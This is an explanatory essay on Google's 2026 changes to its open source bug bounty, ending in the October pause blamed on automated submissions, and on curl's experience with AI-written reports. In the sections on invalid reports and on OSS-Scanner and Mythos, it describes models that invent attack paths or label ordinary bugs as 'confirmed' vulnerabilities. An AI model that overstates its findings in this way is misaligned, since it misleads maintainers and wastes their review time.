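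Two imaginary reports of memory corruption in a flagship project show the difference. A researcher writes one by hand after a week of careful study, but can't reproduce the flaw through an existing target and has no merged patch, so the report fails under the March rule. A model writes all of the other and attaches an input that crashes an existing target, so that report passes this test and the panel can consider it. Google was checking the evidence that came with a report. A ban on model-written reports would have required it to work out who or what had written each one, which is much harder.

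AI-assisted work can produce this kind of evidence. FuzzingBrain used AI-written targets to find three vulnerabilities in the Java version of Apache Avro, a system for storing and exchanging data, and merged pull requests fixed all three. Avro isn't a Google project, but a researcher who did the same with a Google library would have had the merged patches Google was asking for.

The requirement was also much narrower than a ban. It didn't apply to the lower tiers, nor to leaked tokens, faulty workflows or failed HTML sanitizers, whether a person or a model had found them.

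The mistake spread anyway. A summary of the InfoWorld story on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, opened by saying that "Google is banning AI-generated submissions", although it went on to describe the proof requirement correctly. In April InfoWorld wrote that Google had "put a halt to AI-generated submissions". Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* repeated this, as did Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026), which cited InfoWorld. The other publications were all relying on InfoWorld, but a reader who saw their reports might have thought that each had confirmed the ban.

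InfoWorld was right that Google was unhappy with AI-generated reports and had changed the rules because of them. By October, journalists were describing the March post more accurately. Rudra set out the two kinds of proof without mentioning a ban. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, also mentioned no ban and wrote that Google had required stronger evidence for some reports.

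### The withdrawals of April 2026

Google updated the same post in April and went considerably further. As Rudra describes it, the company made two changes:

- In OT2 and OT3, the standard and low-priority tiers, it stopped offering rewards or credit for product vulnerabilities and other security issues.
- In OT2, it cut the top reward for a supply chain compromise to $3,133.70.

Keverenge mentions the loss of rewards as part of the March tightening, probably because both sets of changes appeared in one post.

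This made little financial difference for OT3, since Google already paid nothing for flaws in low-priority projects. But researchers lost public credit for their finds there, which can matter to people who will never win a large reward. Google publishes a leaderboard of its bug hunters, and someone looking for a first job in security might be glad to appear on it. On a Privacy Guides podcast, the hosts speculated that many people who send poor AI-written bug reports want to make their GitHub history look better to employers. If they are right, removing only the money would have left those people with a reason to continue.

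The change to OT2 mattered more. If OT2 replaced the standard tier as the default, Google stopped paying for product vulnerabilities in most projects where it had previously paid for them. Some formerly standard projects may have moved up to OT1 and kept their rewards.

The maximum supply chain reward in OT2 also fell by more than three quarters, from $13,337 to $3,133.70. By October the minimum was $500, down from $1,337 a year earlier. In 2024 Google had paid adnanthekhan $7,500 for the leaky workflow in Flank, which it classed as a standard project at the time. A researcher who found the same flaw in an OT2 project after April 2026 could expect less than half that amount.

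This cut fits Google's stated aim of focusing on "real-world impact", since lower rewards in less important projects would steer researchers towards the flagships, where supply chain reports could still earn $31,337. Google's complaint about invented or trivial memory flaws doesn't explain it, because a report about a faulty workflow involves a different kind of evidence.

### One flaw at three dates

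A hypothetical bug shows how the terms changed. A C++ parser reads a length from a file and uses it without checking it, so an attacker can send a file with a false length, overwrite part of the program's memory and alter another user's data. This is clearly a product vulnerability, because Google lists memory corruption in a file parser as an example of one. In this example, the researcher is the first to report the bug, and Google agrees it is real.

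The reward depends on whether the parser belongs to a flagship project or to one that Google ranked as standard in 2025 and OT2 in 2026:

| Date of report | Flagship project (OT0) | Standard project (OT2) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $500 to $7,500 | $101 to $3,133.70 |
| Late March 2026 | $500 to $7,500, but only with an OSS-Fuzz reproduction or a merged patch | $101 to $3,133.70 |
| May 2026 | $500 to $7,500, with the same condition | Nothing, and no credit |

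The 2026 figures are based on the assumption that Google kept its 2025 amounts wherever it did not announce a change. This is probably correct for flagship projects, because in early October Google's overview page still listed rewards of up to $7,500 for product vulnerabilities, as Rudra noticed.

In September 2025, both flagship and standard reports needed a working proof of concept and a believable attack scenario. By late March, flagship reports also needed one of the two new proofs, but standard reports did not. A researcher with a good proof of concept but no suitable fuzz target or merged patch could therefore earn nothing for a flaw in a flagship project, yet up to $3,133.70 for the same flaw in a less important one. This gave anyone sending large numbers of unproven reports a reason to move down a tier, and some may have done so in the few weeks before Google withdrew the OT2 rewards.

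By May, the researcher with the OT2 flaw could expect no payment for reporting it, however good the proof, though a fix might still earn something from the separate Patch Rewards Program. In the flagship project, a researcher who could make an existing fuzz target crash was no worse off than in September 2025.

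## What the October 2026 pause stopped and what it left open

Google announced the pause on X on 1 October 2026, the day it took effect, and amended the programme's rules to match. In the post, Google said which reports it would stop taking and which it would still handle, suggested alternatives, and blamed a rise in automated submissions. In the rules, it added an exception for some cloud projects and promised an update in early 2027. Several journalists misreported parts of the post and the rules.

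### Every new product vulnerability

Google wrote in the post that it was "temporarily no longer accepting OSS VRP product vulnerability submissions". Markovic quotes the rules as giving the date "as of October 1, 2026", so a report filed that day was already too late. TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026) put the cut-off "after October 1", which would have given researchers one more day.

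Whether Google accepts a new report depends on the class of the flaw. Rudra noticed that Google had not limited the pause to particular tiers, and it made no exception for flaws found without AI. In March a researcher could satisfy Google's new proof requirement by crashing an existing OSS-Fuzz target, but since October Google has not accepted such reports, even with that proof. A researcher who uses AI to find a workflow that leaks a token can still report it, because that is a supply chain compromise.

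Google made no exception for severe flaws, although TechSpot wrote that reports about "particularly dangerous flaws are safe as well". The mistake may have come from Google's statement in the post that the pause would not affect supply chain reports "or any outstanding reports", where "outstanding" means pending rather than excellent. The pause would apply even to a flaw like the one in Log4j.

The pause had a smaller financial effect than the rule change suggests, because Google had already stopped paying for product vulnerabilities in OT2 and OT3 projects in April. In October it withdrew rewards only in the top two tiers. In the lower tiers, researchers lost a way to report flaws, but they would have received neither money nor credit for those reports.

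Because Google announced the pause on the day it began, researchers had no time to finish work in progress. The pause was especially hard on researchers whom Google's rules had required to wait. Suppose a researcher found a flaw in an outside library that a Google project uses, and the library's owner released a fix on 10 September. If Google was still applying its 2025 rule on dependencies, the researcher had to wait 30 days before reporting the flaw to Google, and by 10 October the pause had begun. The same could have happened to a researcher who had found a memory flaw in a flagship project and was waiting for maintainers to merge a patch as proof.

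### Pending reports and supply chain reports

Reports filed before 1 October stay in the queue. Google can still reject them for the usual reasons, such as a missing proof of concept or an earlier report of the same flaw, but not because of the pause. Researchers with pending reports can no longer look up the likely reward in the rules, because the amended table lists no amounts for product vulnerabilities in any tier, as Markovic reported on 5 October.

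Google was slower to update its overview page. Two days after Markovic's article, Rudra found that the page still listed rewards of up to $7,500 for product vulnerabilities. A researcher who read only that page could have spent weeks on a flaw that Google would not consider. The amended rules are the better guide, since Google changed them to carry out the pause.

Google still accepts supply chain reports and pays from $500 for an OT2 project up to $31,337 for a flagship. Several news stories gave the impression that this offer had ended too. Poireault began by saying that Google had suspended its open source bounty, and mentioned only near the end that supply chain reports were unaffected. Arntz (2026), in *Google pauses open source bug bounty program after rise in AI submissions*, also opened by saying that Google had stopped accepting submissions to the programme. A week later, Garland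 (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, wrote that Google had suspended its paid programme and had "previously awarded up to $31,337", although Google was still offering that top reward for supply chain compromises in flagship projects.

Researchers now have a reason to present product vulnerabilities as supply chain compromises. Before October, a report's class affected only the size of the reward, but now it can determine whether Google considers the report at all. Someone who finds a flaw in Bazel that could corrupt other companies' programs might sincerely argue that this is a supply chain problem, although it probably falls outside Google's narrower definition. Google's reviewers will have to read at least part of such a report before rejecting it, so the pause won't spare them all the work that product vulnerabilities cause.

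### The third class of report

Google's post covers product vulnerabilities, supply chain reports and pending reports, but not "other security issues", a class that includes leaked passwords in employees' personal files. In April, Google ended rewards and credit for these issues in OT2 and OT3 projects. It doesn't seem to have changed the rules for them again in October, so researchers can probably still report them for OT0 and OT1 projects. In 2025, Google paid $1,000 for such a report about a flagship project.

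This is an inference, based on Google having named only one class to close, which was a different one. Google's reassurance about what would stay open didn't mention this class either, and journalists didn't ask about it. A researcher who has found a password that gives write access to Angular should report it anyway. Google almost certainly doesn't want the password left in public view, and it might classify the report as a supply chain compromise.

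The pause covers some problems but not other, very similar ones. Google will not accept new reports about insecure code examples in its documentation, but for projects in the top two tiers it probably still accepts reports about installation instructions that endanger a project's own developers.

### Flaws that affect Google Cloud

In the amended rules, Google said it may still accept reports of some product vulnerabilities through the Cloud VRP. The vulnerability must be in one of certain Google Cloud repositories and affect a Cloud product.

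Google publishes libraries that customers build into their own programs to use its cloud services. Suppose one of these libraries doesn't properly check that it is connected to Google's server, so an attacker on the same network can read a customer's files as they are uploaded to Google's storage service. A report of this flaw would have a good chance of qualifying for the exception, because the flaw affects people who use a Cloud product. The exception wouldn't apply to a flaw in a Google font-reading library that no Cloud product used, however serious the flaw was.

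The exception could be worth a lot of money to a researcher who qualifies. In a pre-2026 edition of Google's *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, typical rewards for a flaw that lets an attacker run code on the customer's side ranged from $200 in the least important products to $20,000 in the most important. Google included flaws in software development kits, the sets of libraries that customers use to connect to a service, in this category. Under the OSS VRP, it typically paid at most $7,500 for a product vulnerability.

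The Cloud VRP also adjusts rewards for report quality. Under its rules, Google multiplied the reward by 1.5 if the researcher explained the root cause and proposed a patch or another effective remedy, and halved it for a poor report. Reviewers judged the impact the researcher had shown, rather than what might be possible. Researchers could test only their own accounts, and Google did not authorise them to attack applications that customers run on its cloud.

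A researcher using the exception should therefore select the Cloud VRP on Google's form and explain which product the flaw affects. Choosing the wrong programme used to matter less, because Google promised to pass each report to whichever panel could pay the most for it. If the Cloud VRP's reviewers now decide that a flaw affects only an open source library, the panel that would once have considered the report will not do so, because it is no longer taking new reports of that kind.

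### Google's other bounties

Google encouraged researchers to "find impact across our other VRP programs and submit there instead". The word "impact" suggests that researchers must show that the flaw endangers something the other programme covers, not just send the same report there.

This is sometimes possible, because Google uses its open source code in its own products. For example, the OSS VRP's overview page lists Angular's insecure handling of the sandbox attribute. If a Google website built with Angular used this feature to display pages from strangers, a researcher might be able to run an attacker's code on that website. The researcher could report the attack to Google's general bounty for its web services that handle sensitive user data. Google would then probably fix the mistake in Angular too, which would protect everyone else who uses it.

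But outsiders often can't tell which features of a library Google's own services use, so finding a vulnerable service could take longer than finding the original flaw. Other flaws don't affect Google's products at all. If a bank uses the affected feature and Google doesn't, the researcher can tell the bank, which might have its own bounty, but other companies with the same problem wouldn't be warned. The OSS VRP was useful for these flaws because its definition of a product vulnerability covered all software built with Google's code, whoever made it.

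### The Patch Rewards Program

Google also named the Patch Rewards Program as an alternative. A developer who gets a project's maintainers to merge a patch can claim a reward once the patch has gone a month without being reverted. According to Rudra, rewards in October 2026 ranged from $100 to $15,000.

That range matches the amounts in an earlier edition of Google's *Patch Rewards Program Rules*, which gives a fuller breakdown:

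| Improvement | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Complicated, and almost certain to prevent major vulnerabilities | $15,000 | $5,000 |
| Moderately complex, with clear security benefits | $7,500 | $1,337 |
| Fairly simple, or with speculative benefits | $2,000 | $500 |
| Very small but still worthwhile | $500 | $100 |

These tiers are separate from the OSS VRP's OT0 to OT3. Tier 1 covers projects on a list that Google keeps on GitHub, and tier 2 covers projects that use OSS-Fuzz. A developer can therefore earn money for improving software that Google doesn't maintain.

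Google designed the programme mainly for hardening, which means changing a program so that a whole class of mistakes becomes impossible or does less damage. For example, a developer might replace a C++ library that reads untrusted files with a Rust equivalent, because Rust prevents most memory corruption. Google says it considers patches for a single vulnerability case by case and generally doesn't pay for one-line fixes to crashes that no attacker could exploit.

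For most people who find flaws, this makes the programme a poor substitute for the paused bounty. Finding a memory flaw in a file parser and proving it is dangerous might take a week, while the repair might be one extra line that checks a length. Before October, the finder could have earned up to $7,500 for reporting this flaw in a flagship project. The repair would count as a very small patch and earn $500 or $100, if Google's panel agreed to pay.

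To earn more, a developer has to do different work, such as redesigning the parser so that this kind of mistake can't occur anywhere in it. The maintainers may not want a stranger to redesign their parser, and Google says it will not overrule them or try to change their minds. The panel may also split the reward with the maintainers, particularly if the patch took them a lot of work.

Under the earlier rules, Google also limited each developer to submitting three patches a month, none more than twelve months old, and encouraged people to combine small changes into one claim. Someone using a model to produce hundreds of tiny patches would soon reach the limit, but maintainers would still have to deal with the patches before Google's limit on claims applied.

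### Reporting a flaw without payment

TechSpot described the change as a pause in "monetary rewards", and an organisation can stop paying for reports but still accept them, as Node.js and Intel have done. Node.js, software that runs JavaScript on servers, lost the outside funding for its bounty in 2026. Its team stopped paying but continued to accept and triage reports through HackerOne, a company that manages bug reports for other organisations, according to Slashdot. Intel moved to a reporting programme without bounties, reportedly also in response to AI-generated reports, according to Arntz.

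Google ended payment in the lower tiers in April and closed the reporting route itself in October. The alternatives in its October post all offer rewards, so none is an unpaid channel for reporting product vulnerabilities.

A project's own maintainers can still accept reports during the pause. Open source projects usually publish a security policy, often in a file called SECURITY.md, with instructions for contacting the maintainers privately. Someone who finds a flaw in Go, Angular or Protocol Buffers should start with that project's policy. If it lists the maintainers' own address, the finder can write to them without going through the bounty. Some projects also turn on a GitHub feature that lets anyone send a private report through the repository.

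A Google project's policy may instead send people to the general form that Google uses for most of its bounties, including the OSS VRP. Google doesn't explain in its post how staff will handle a product vulnerability report sent through this form by someone who doesn't want a reward. They might read it, or close it because of the pause. If they close it, the finder could publicly ask the project's maintainers for a private contact, without giving any details of the flaw.

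Someone who finds a flaw in an outside library can still report it to the library's owner. Google's 2025 rules already required this, and the owner's fix would protect the library's other users as well as Google.

The most urgent case is a flaw that attackers are already using. Google's vulnerability disclosure policy says the company supports researchers who publish details of such a flaw if the vendor has issued neither a patch nor a warning after seven days, because more people are harmed each day. A researcher could reasonably hold Google to the same deadline. But the vendor can use those seven days only if someone there has read the report, so it matters that the finder can reach someone responsible for the code.

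### Where six reports would go

The table below applies the October terms to six hypothetical reports. The first four concern a flagship project, and the amounts for the first assume that Google still uses its pre-pause terms.

| Report | Where it goes | Possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| Memory corruption in a file parser, filed on 30 September | Stays in the OSS VRP | $500 to $7,500, with the proof that Google has required since March |
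| The same flaw, filed on 2 October | The project's own security contact | None from the OSS VRP |
| A leaked credential for publishing packages | OSS VRP, as a supply chain compromise | Up to $31,337 |
| A build workflow that lets a stranger alter the packages | OSS VRP, as a supply chain compromise | Up to $31,337 |
| A product vulnerability in a Google Cloud repository | Cloud VRP, if the flaw affects a Cloud product and Google accepts the report | Depends on the product and the damage |
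| A hardening patch that maintainers have merged | Patch Rewards Program, after a month without a revert | $100 to $15,000 |

The person who missed the deadline by two days has other options. If an attacker can trigger the parser flaw in one of Google's own services, another bounty may cover it. They could also write a fix, get the maintainers to merge it and claim a patch reward a month later, though it would probably be small.

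The leaked credential might earn far less if the finder came across it in an employee's personal files, because Google could then treat it as another security issue.

### What Google promised for 2027

Google wrote in the rules that it would "continue to reformat and work on this aspect" of the programme and "commit to giving an update in Q1 2027". The first quarter ends on 31 March, so researchers may have to wait six months from the start of the pause to hear more. Google promised only an update, as Arntz correctly noted, and gave no reopening date. Poireault wrote that Google had suspended the bounty "until 2027", which sounds as if it will reopen then.

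Google would keep this promise whether it reopened the category in March with stricter rules, announced that the pause would last another year, or announced that product vulnerabilities would never return. The words "temporarily" and "reformat" suggest that Google intends to bring the category back in some form, and there is no obvious reason to doubt this, although Google could still cancel the whole programme. There seemed to be no further news by early December 2026.

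Some researchers may want to wait until Google starts paying again before they report a flaw, but they would endanger users and risk losing the reward. Under the 2025 rules, Google paid only for flaws in the latest version of a project, so a researcher would get nothing if the developers fixed the flaw in the meantime, perhaps without realising it was a vulnerability. Another researcher might also report it first on the day the category reopens. The new terms might exclude the project or require a kind of proof that the researcher can't provide.

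## What Google said about the volume and validity of reports

Google explained the pause in one sentence of its October post, blaming "a significant rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of which are not valid", as quoted by Poireault. In March, its engineers had written of a "massive surge in AI-generated reports". Google seems to have said nothing else publicly about the number or quality of the reports it was receiving.

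In March the engineers also explained what was wrong with the reports. According to Keverenge, some contained hallucinated (invented) accounts of how an attacker could trigger a flaw. Others identified real coding mistakes, such as buffer overflows, but in code that no input could reach or in places where the mistake hardly affected security. Google did not say how common each problem was. In October it gave a rough proportion of invalid reports but did not say what made them invalid. Most of the October reports may well have been invented or trivial, but the March explanation is not enough to establish this, because AI models improved and Google changed its rules twice in the more than six months between the two statements.

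Google's October statement that most submissions were invalid covers only the *automated* ones, not all the reports it received. In 2025, 62 out of 192 reports earned a reward. If the programme received the same reports in 2026, plus 200 automated ones of which 5% were good, about 18% of all the reports would be good. With 1,000 automated reports, the share would be about 9%. Google's statement fits both cases, but the first means about four extra reports a week and the second about nineteen.

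By early December 2026 Google had apparently not published a count of reports for the year, a rejection rate, a definition of "automated" or an explanation of how its staff recognise an automated report. It published a review of its bounties for 2025, so some of these figures may appear in a review for 2026.

A high rejection rate would be new for the OSS VRP, which rewarded almost a third of its reports in 2025, but not for Google's general reporting form, where an estimated 90% of reports are insignificant.

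### What "automated" could mean

Most journalists replaced Google's word with a more specific one. Poireault's headline blamed "AI Vulnerability Reports". *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (Fadilpašić, 2026) quoted the words "significant rise" but added "in AI submissions" outside the quotation. Markovic called the reports "AI slop", a term for careless, low-quality material produced with AI. Google's statements in March made it reasonable to assume that AI was involved, but reports can be automated without AI, and those written with AI can be careful and correct.

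People can automate some or all of the work of finding a flaw, checking it, writing the report and sending it. If someone uses a scanner that doesn't use AI to flag suspicious lines of code and a script to send each result to Google, the reports are automated but not AI-generated. A report can also be AI-generated but sent by hand, as when someone asks a chatbot to find bugs in a file and pastes its answer into Google's form without reading it.

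AI-assisted work is a separate category. One researcher might have a model search a library for a week, discard most of what it finds, reproduce one flaw and write the report personally. Another might find a flaw without help and use a model to translate the report into English. The second report could look more artificial, even though the model had no part in the discovery. An AI agent could also do everything, from the search to a working demonstration, and report a real flaw.

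Google hasn't said which of these it counts as automated. Its reviewers see the finished report, the proof of concept and perhaps the sender's earlier submissions. Fifty reports from one account in an hour would be strong evidence of automation, but the style of a single report is much weaker evidence. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a program and library for transferring data over the internet that runs in billions of devices. In *High-Quality Chaos*, published in April, Stenberg (2026) wrote that almost every security report curl received now used AI to some degree, and that the wording showed it. He also considered most of the reports good by then. If Google's reviewers had judged by wording alone, they would have grouped good reports with bad ones.

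They might instead have called a report automated partly because it was bad. Careless AI-assisted reports would then count as automated and careful ones as human work, so it would not be surprising that most automated reports were invalid.

### A real overflow that no input can reach

"Not valid" is just as vague. Google might reject a report because the flaw it describes doesn't exist, but it might also reject an accurate report because the bug is harmless, someone else has already reported it, or the rules exclude the project.

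Suppose a function copies a user's name into a 64-byte block of memory without checking the name's length. Only one other part of the program calls this function, and it always cuts the name to 32 bytes first. A model reads the function and reports a buffer overflow. The function does lack a check, but no name a user types can overflow the block. Any claim in the report that an attacker could take over the server by sending a 500-character name would be false.

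Google complained about reports of this kind in March, and its 2025 rules for the programme appear to exclude "issues with negligible security impact". The project's maintainers might still want to know about the bug, because another developer could later call the same function from somewhere that doesn't shorten the name, and the missing check takes one line to add. The bug is worth fixing, but Google would be right to reject the report as a vulnerability.

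Duplicates are also likely to become more common as more people use similar models to search the same code. Two researchers might accurately report the same serious flaw in a file parser, but only the first would normally earn a reward. A change in scope could also have increased the share of invalid reports by October, if Google counted product vulnerabilities in OT2 and OT3 projects as invalid after it stopped rewarding them in April.

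The clearest example of how much the definition matters comes from curl. In late October 2026 one of its maintainers signed the project up for OSS-Scanner, a service in which the AI company Anthropic scans important open source projects for flaws. On 5 November Anthropic sent the team 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's first verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
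|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The wrong finding had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have added a vulnerability to curl. But 41 of the 45 findings, or 91%, identified a real problem. Stenberg concluded that the reports were high quality but far too readily labelled bugs as vulnerabilities. Only 11% were vulnerabilities, so someone counting only those as valid could truthfully have described the same batch as mostly invalid.

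The curl team had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so it might have accepted a few more of the 45 a year earlier. It had also asked for the scan, while Google was dealing with strangers who hoped to be paid. Still, Google's October sentence could describe either nonsense or bug reports like the ones curl received.

### What happened at curl

curl has published more about AI-generated security reports than any other project, mostly because Stenberg blogs about them so often. It opened its bounty in 2019. It received a growing number of junk reports during 2025, and Stenberg estimated that fewer than 5% of that year's reports were legitimate, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). *curl Removes Bug Bounties* records that Stenberg also knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led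 to corrections in this period.

Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that curl would end its bounty on 31 January to try to reduce what he called "terror reporting". The project also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. Less than a month later, Stenberg admitted in *curl security moves again* (2026) that the move had been a mistake, and in March curl returned to HackerOne without bringing back the bounty.

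On 3 April Stenberg wrote that the "AI slop tsunami" had become a "plain security report tsunami" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said that many of the reports were really good and that they took up hours of his day. A typical week was less dramatic. In *Daniel's week*, his email of 11 April 2026, he counted seven new reports, of which the team confirmed one. According to his next email, the team confirmed another vulnerability a week later, but then decided it was just a bug. If curl's own developers can be unsure whether a bug is a vulnerability, it isn't surprising that models and their users get it wrong.

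According to daily.dev's summary of *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg said that about 15% to 16% of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities, about the same share as before the slop. He wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that by late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. Twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release, a record for the project, and by 12 June there were eighteen. In November he put the total for 2026 so far at 81.

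Most of these flaws were minor. On 15 September, however, a researcher at Anthropic used OSS-Scanner to find a mistake in how curl handles uploads. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could have exploited the mistake to run its own code on the machine doing the uploading. The curl team rated it high severity and brought forward its next release to fix it.

Stenberg wrote in the autumn that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring. AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months, but he refused to call them slop because they were usually accurate, if much too long. About 43% of the year's reports described bugs that were not vulnerabilities. If about 15% described vulnerabilities, around two-fifths described neither a bug nor a vulnerability. So even at curl, about 85% of reports did not lead to a confirmed vulnerability in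 what Stenberg considers a period of high quality.

### Could Google and curl both be right?

Google said in October that most automated submissions were invalid, while Stenberg was saying that curl was no longer getting AI slop. Part of the difference may be that Google was rejecting real but harmless bugs, which make up much of curl's queue.

Money is another possible explanation. curl had stopped paying by the time its reports improved, while Google still offered up to $7,500 for a product vulnerability in a flagship project. People who send unchecked reports in the hope of a reward therefore had a reason to choose Google over curl. But curl's experience doesn't prove that ending payments improves reports, because models were getting better during the same months. Stenberg also polled other developers on the social network Mastodon, and they described the same change in dozens of large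 projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Django. The poll was informal, but it suggests that curl's decision to stop paying wasn't the only cause.

The code may matter too. People have searched curl for flaws for decades, and its team knows it well. Google's thousands of repositories include plenty of obscure code in which a model could find missing checks. The people reviewing the reports may not have written that code, so they could take longer to discover that an overflow is harmless.

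curl is a good reason to doubt headlines that treat AI-generated reports and slop as the same thing. It can't tell us what was in Google's queue, though, and Google's staff have read those reports while outsiders have not. They also had a decision to justify, so it would help if they published a breakdown.

### Figures from bounty companies and Google's own researchers

The closest figure to Google's March complaint comes from Bugcrowd, which runs bounties for other organisations. Its submissions more than quadrupled over three weeks in March 2026, and most were false or low quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. A surge at another company at the same time makes Google's account more believable. But Bugcrowd's figure covers many kinds of organisation over only a few weeks, so it doesn't show how many reports Google was receiving by October.

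HackerOne, Bugcrowd's competitor, counted 85,000 valid reports in 2025. That number shows that bounties still produce a lot of useful work, but it has almost no bearing on Google's claim, because it covers the year before the pause and can't be turned into a rate without the number of invalid reports. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, said more recently that the company was seeing more "higher quality" AI-assisted reports, and warned against dismissing AI-generated ones outright. HackerOne sells tools for checking such reports, so it benefits if customers believe there are many of them and that some are worth reading. But Sprague's description matches that of Stenberg, who has nothing to sell in that market.

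The day before the pause, Google's threat researchers published *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which found that AI was measurably changing the pace at which people discover flaws. The Record reported that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed worldwide rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. That count covers published flaws in all kinds of software and excludes reports that reviewers reject. The rise is evidence that people are finding more real vulnerabilities, which could mean more valid reports for Google as well as more invalid ones.

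Trail of Bits' running count is easy to misread in the same way. The totals for merged fixes, waiting fixes and all other bugs add up to 2,036, the number of potential bugs Trail of Bits had reported, so there is no separate total for rejected reports. Dividing the merged fixes by 2,036 gives the share of reports that maintainers have fixed so far, but the share that were valid could be much higher.

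Axios reported on the surge at smaller open source projects, which are often run by volunteers. One person it interviewed estimated that a popular project would normally get two or three bug reports a week, and a less popular one about one a month. Some projects were now receiving hundreds at once. The estimate doesn't include the share of reports that were valid.

### What each valid report costs

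A few numbers show why invalid reports matter even to a company as rich as Google. If a reviewer spends *t* hours on every report and a share *p* of the reports is valid, then *n* reports take *nt* hours and contain *np* valid ones. Each valid report therefore costs *t/p* hours of work. The person interviewed by Axios spoke of the burden on a maintainer if a report takes two to eight hours, which gives these costs:

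| Share of reports that are valid | At 2 hours per report | At 8 hours per report |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8 hours | 32 hours |
| 15% | 13 hours | 53 hours |
| 5% | 40 hours | 160 hours |

If 5% of reports are valid, a reviewer who spends two hours on each report needs a full work week, on average, to find one real vulnerability. At eight hours per report, it takes a month. Google's reviewers are paid specialists and may be faster than volunteers, or slower if they don't know the project's code.

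The formula assumes that valid and invalid reports take equally long to review, but they don't. When 5% of reports are valid, there are 19 invalid ones for each valid one. Suppose the valid report takes eight hours. If the other 19 are obviously made up and take fifteen minutes each, the total is just under 13 hours. If they describe overflows in unreachable code, and each takes four hours to prove harmless, the total is 84 hours. A plausible report of a harmless bug can waste far more time than an absurd one, so it would be useful to know which kind Google was getting in October.

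At the same two to eight hours per report, the OSS VRP's 192 reports in 2025 would have taken between 384 and 1,536 hours, or 6 to 25 hours for each of the 62 rewarded reports. If reports quadrupled in 2026, as they did for a few weeks at Bugcrowd, and the number of rewarded ones stayed the same, the work would grow to between 1,536 and 6,144 hours. That is roughly one to three and a half full-time jobs, and 25 to 99 hours for each rewarded report. Google could staff that, although it might have better uses for those engineers. A twentyfold increase would require roughly four to seventeen full-time jobs, which would make it much easier to see why Google stopped accepting reports.

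A higher share of valid reports doesn't necessarily mean less work. curl received about one report every two days in 2025 and more than one a day in 2026. If each report takes two hours to review, the time spent per valid report fell from at least 40 hours to about 13, but the total work doubled. It probably more than doubled, because a real vulnerability also needs a patch, a search of the project's history for when the bug was introduced, and a public advisory. Stenberg called high volume with high quality a much harder challenge than slop, and his wife became worried about his working hours.

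Google may have too many real flaws to deal with as well as too many bad reports. GrapheneOS, which makes a security-focused version of Android, said that Google was "completely overwhelmed" by vulnerabilities that AI models were finding inside and outside the company, and that this was affecting how Google handled Android's security fixes, Keverenge reported. However, GrapheneOS is an outsider and was talking about Android, which has its own bounty.

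### When someone checks the results first

PageBreak, one of Google's own AI agents, has found more than 500 cross-site scripting flaws in the company's web applications, Keverenge noted. Other agents scan hundreds of millions of lines of infrastructure code and reportedly prevent hundreds of vulnerabilities every month. Keverenge found it amusing that Google had spent months celebrating this work before pausing the bounty for outsiders who do the same thing.

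An agent's findings differ from unchecked reports sent by outsiders. An agent can test for cross-site scripting by trying to make a page run a harmless script, and if the script runs, the flaw is real. Google can also discard an agent's failed attempts before its developers see them, while an outsider who sends an unchecked report leaves that work to Google. The 500 flaws are therefore strong evidence that AI can find real vulnerabilities, but they don't show how many false alarms came with them or how often an unchecked report from a stranger would be right.

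A model's label of "confirmed" is much weaker evidence than a script that runs. In May 2026 curl received a report made with Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had considered too dangerous for public release. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team spent several hours on them and accepted one, of low severity. Three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the last was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

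Even an expert with a good model can submit many findings that someone who knows the project still has to judge. In June, a Trail of Bits security engineer finished a week of looking for flaws in curl, presumably with the help of OpenAI's models, and gave the curl team 22 issues. A few days later, the team was treating one as a confirmed vulnerability. The rest weren't necessarily mistakes, and Stenberg described them as issues of varying severity.

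Stenberg says that AI-generated reports now often include a good demonstration of the problem, which used to be one of the hardest parts of a researcher's job. These demonstrations should help reviewers dismiss invented flaws quickly. They help less with some of the strange combinations of settings that models try in curl, because the demonstration works even though no real application would use those settings together.

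## Whether closing the channel was a sound response

Google has not argued for the pause beyond its one-sentence explanation. Arntz, who writes for the security company Malwarebytes, supplied most of the missing reasoning, and the rest comes from the programme's own history in 2026. Put together, the argument is:

1. Anyone can now produce a plausible vulnerability report at almost no cost.
2. Checking a report still takes hours of an expert's time.
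3. Cash rewards encourage people to send as many reports as they can.
4. Google tightened its rules in March and April, and this did not reduce the load enough.
5. Google should therefore stop taking reports while it redesigns the programme.

Hardly anyone disputes that reports now take little effort to write. The claims about checking, money and the earlier rules are less certain. Even if they are all true, Google needed to close the channel only if no milder measure would have worked.

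### Can software do the checking?

Arntz calls the work of proving or disproving a report "human-intensive", but some flaws take more human work to check than others. In July Google wrote that OSS-Fuzz has a "near-zero false positive rate", while scanners that rely purely on AI agents often raise many false alarms. Much of the checking is therefore done before an engineer sees a fuzzer's result.

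Apple does something similar for more serious attacks, using markers called Target Flags. Capturing one proves that a researcher has a particular degree of control over a device, such as the ability to run code. Apple can verify the capture automatically and tell the researcher the reward immediately, according to BetaNews' *Apple doubles its top bug bounty payout to $2 million*. Google is planning special configurations of Chrome in which researchers can demonstrate certain memory flaws, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*.

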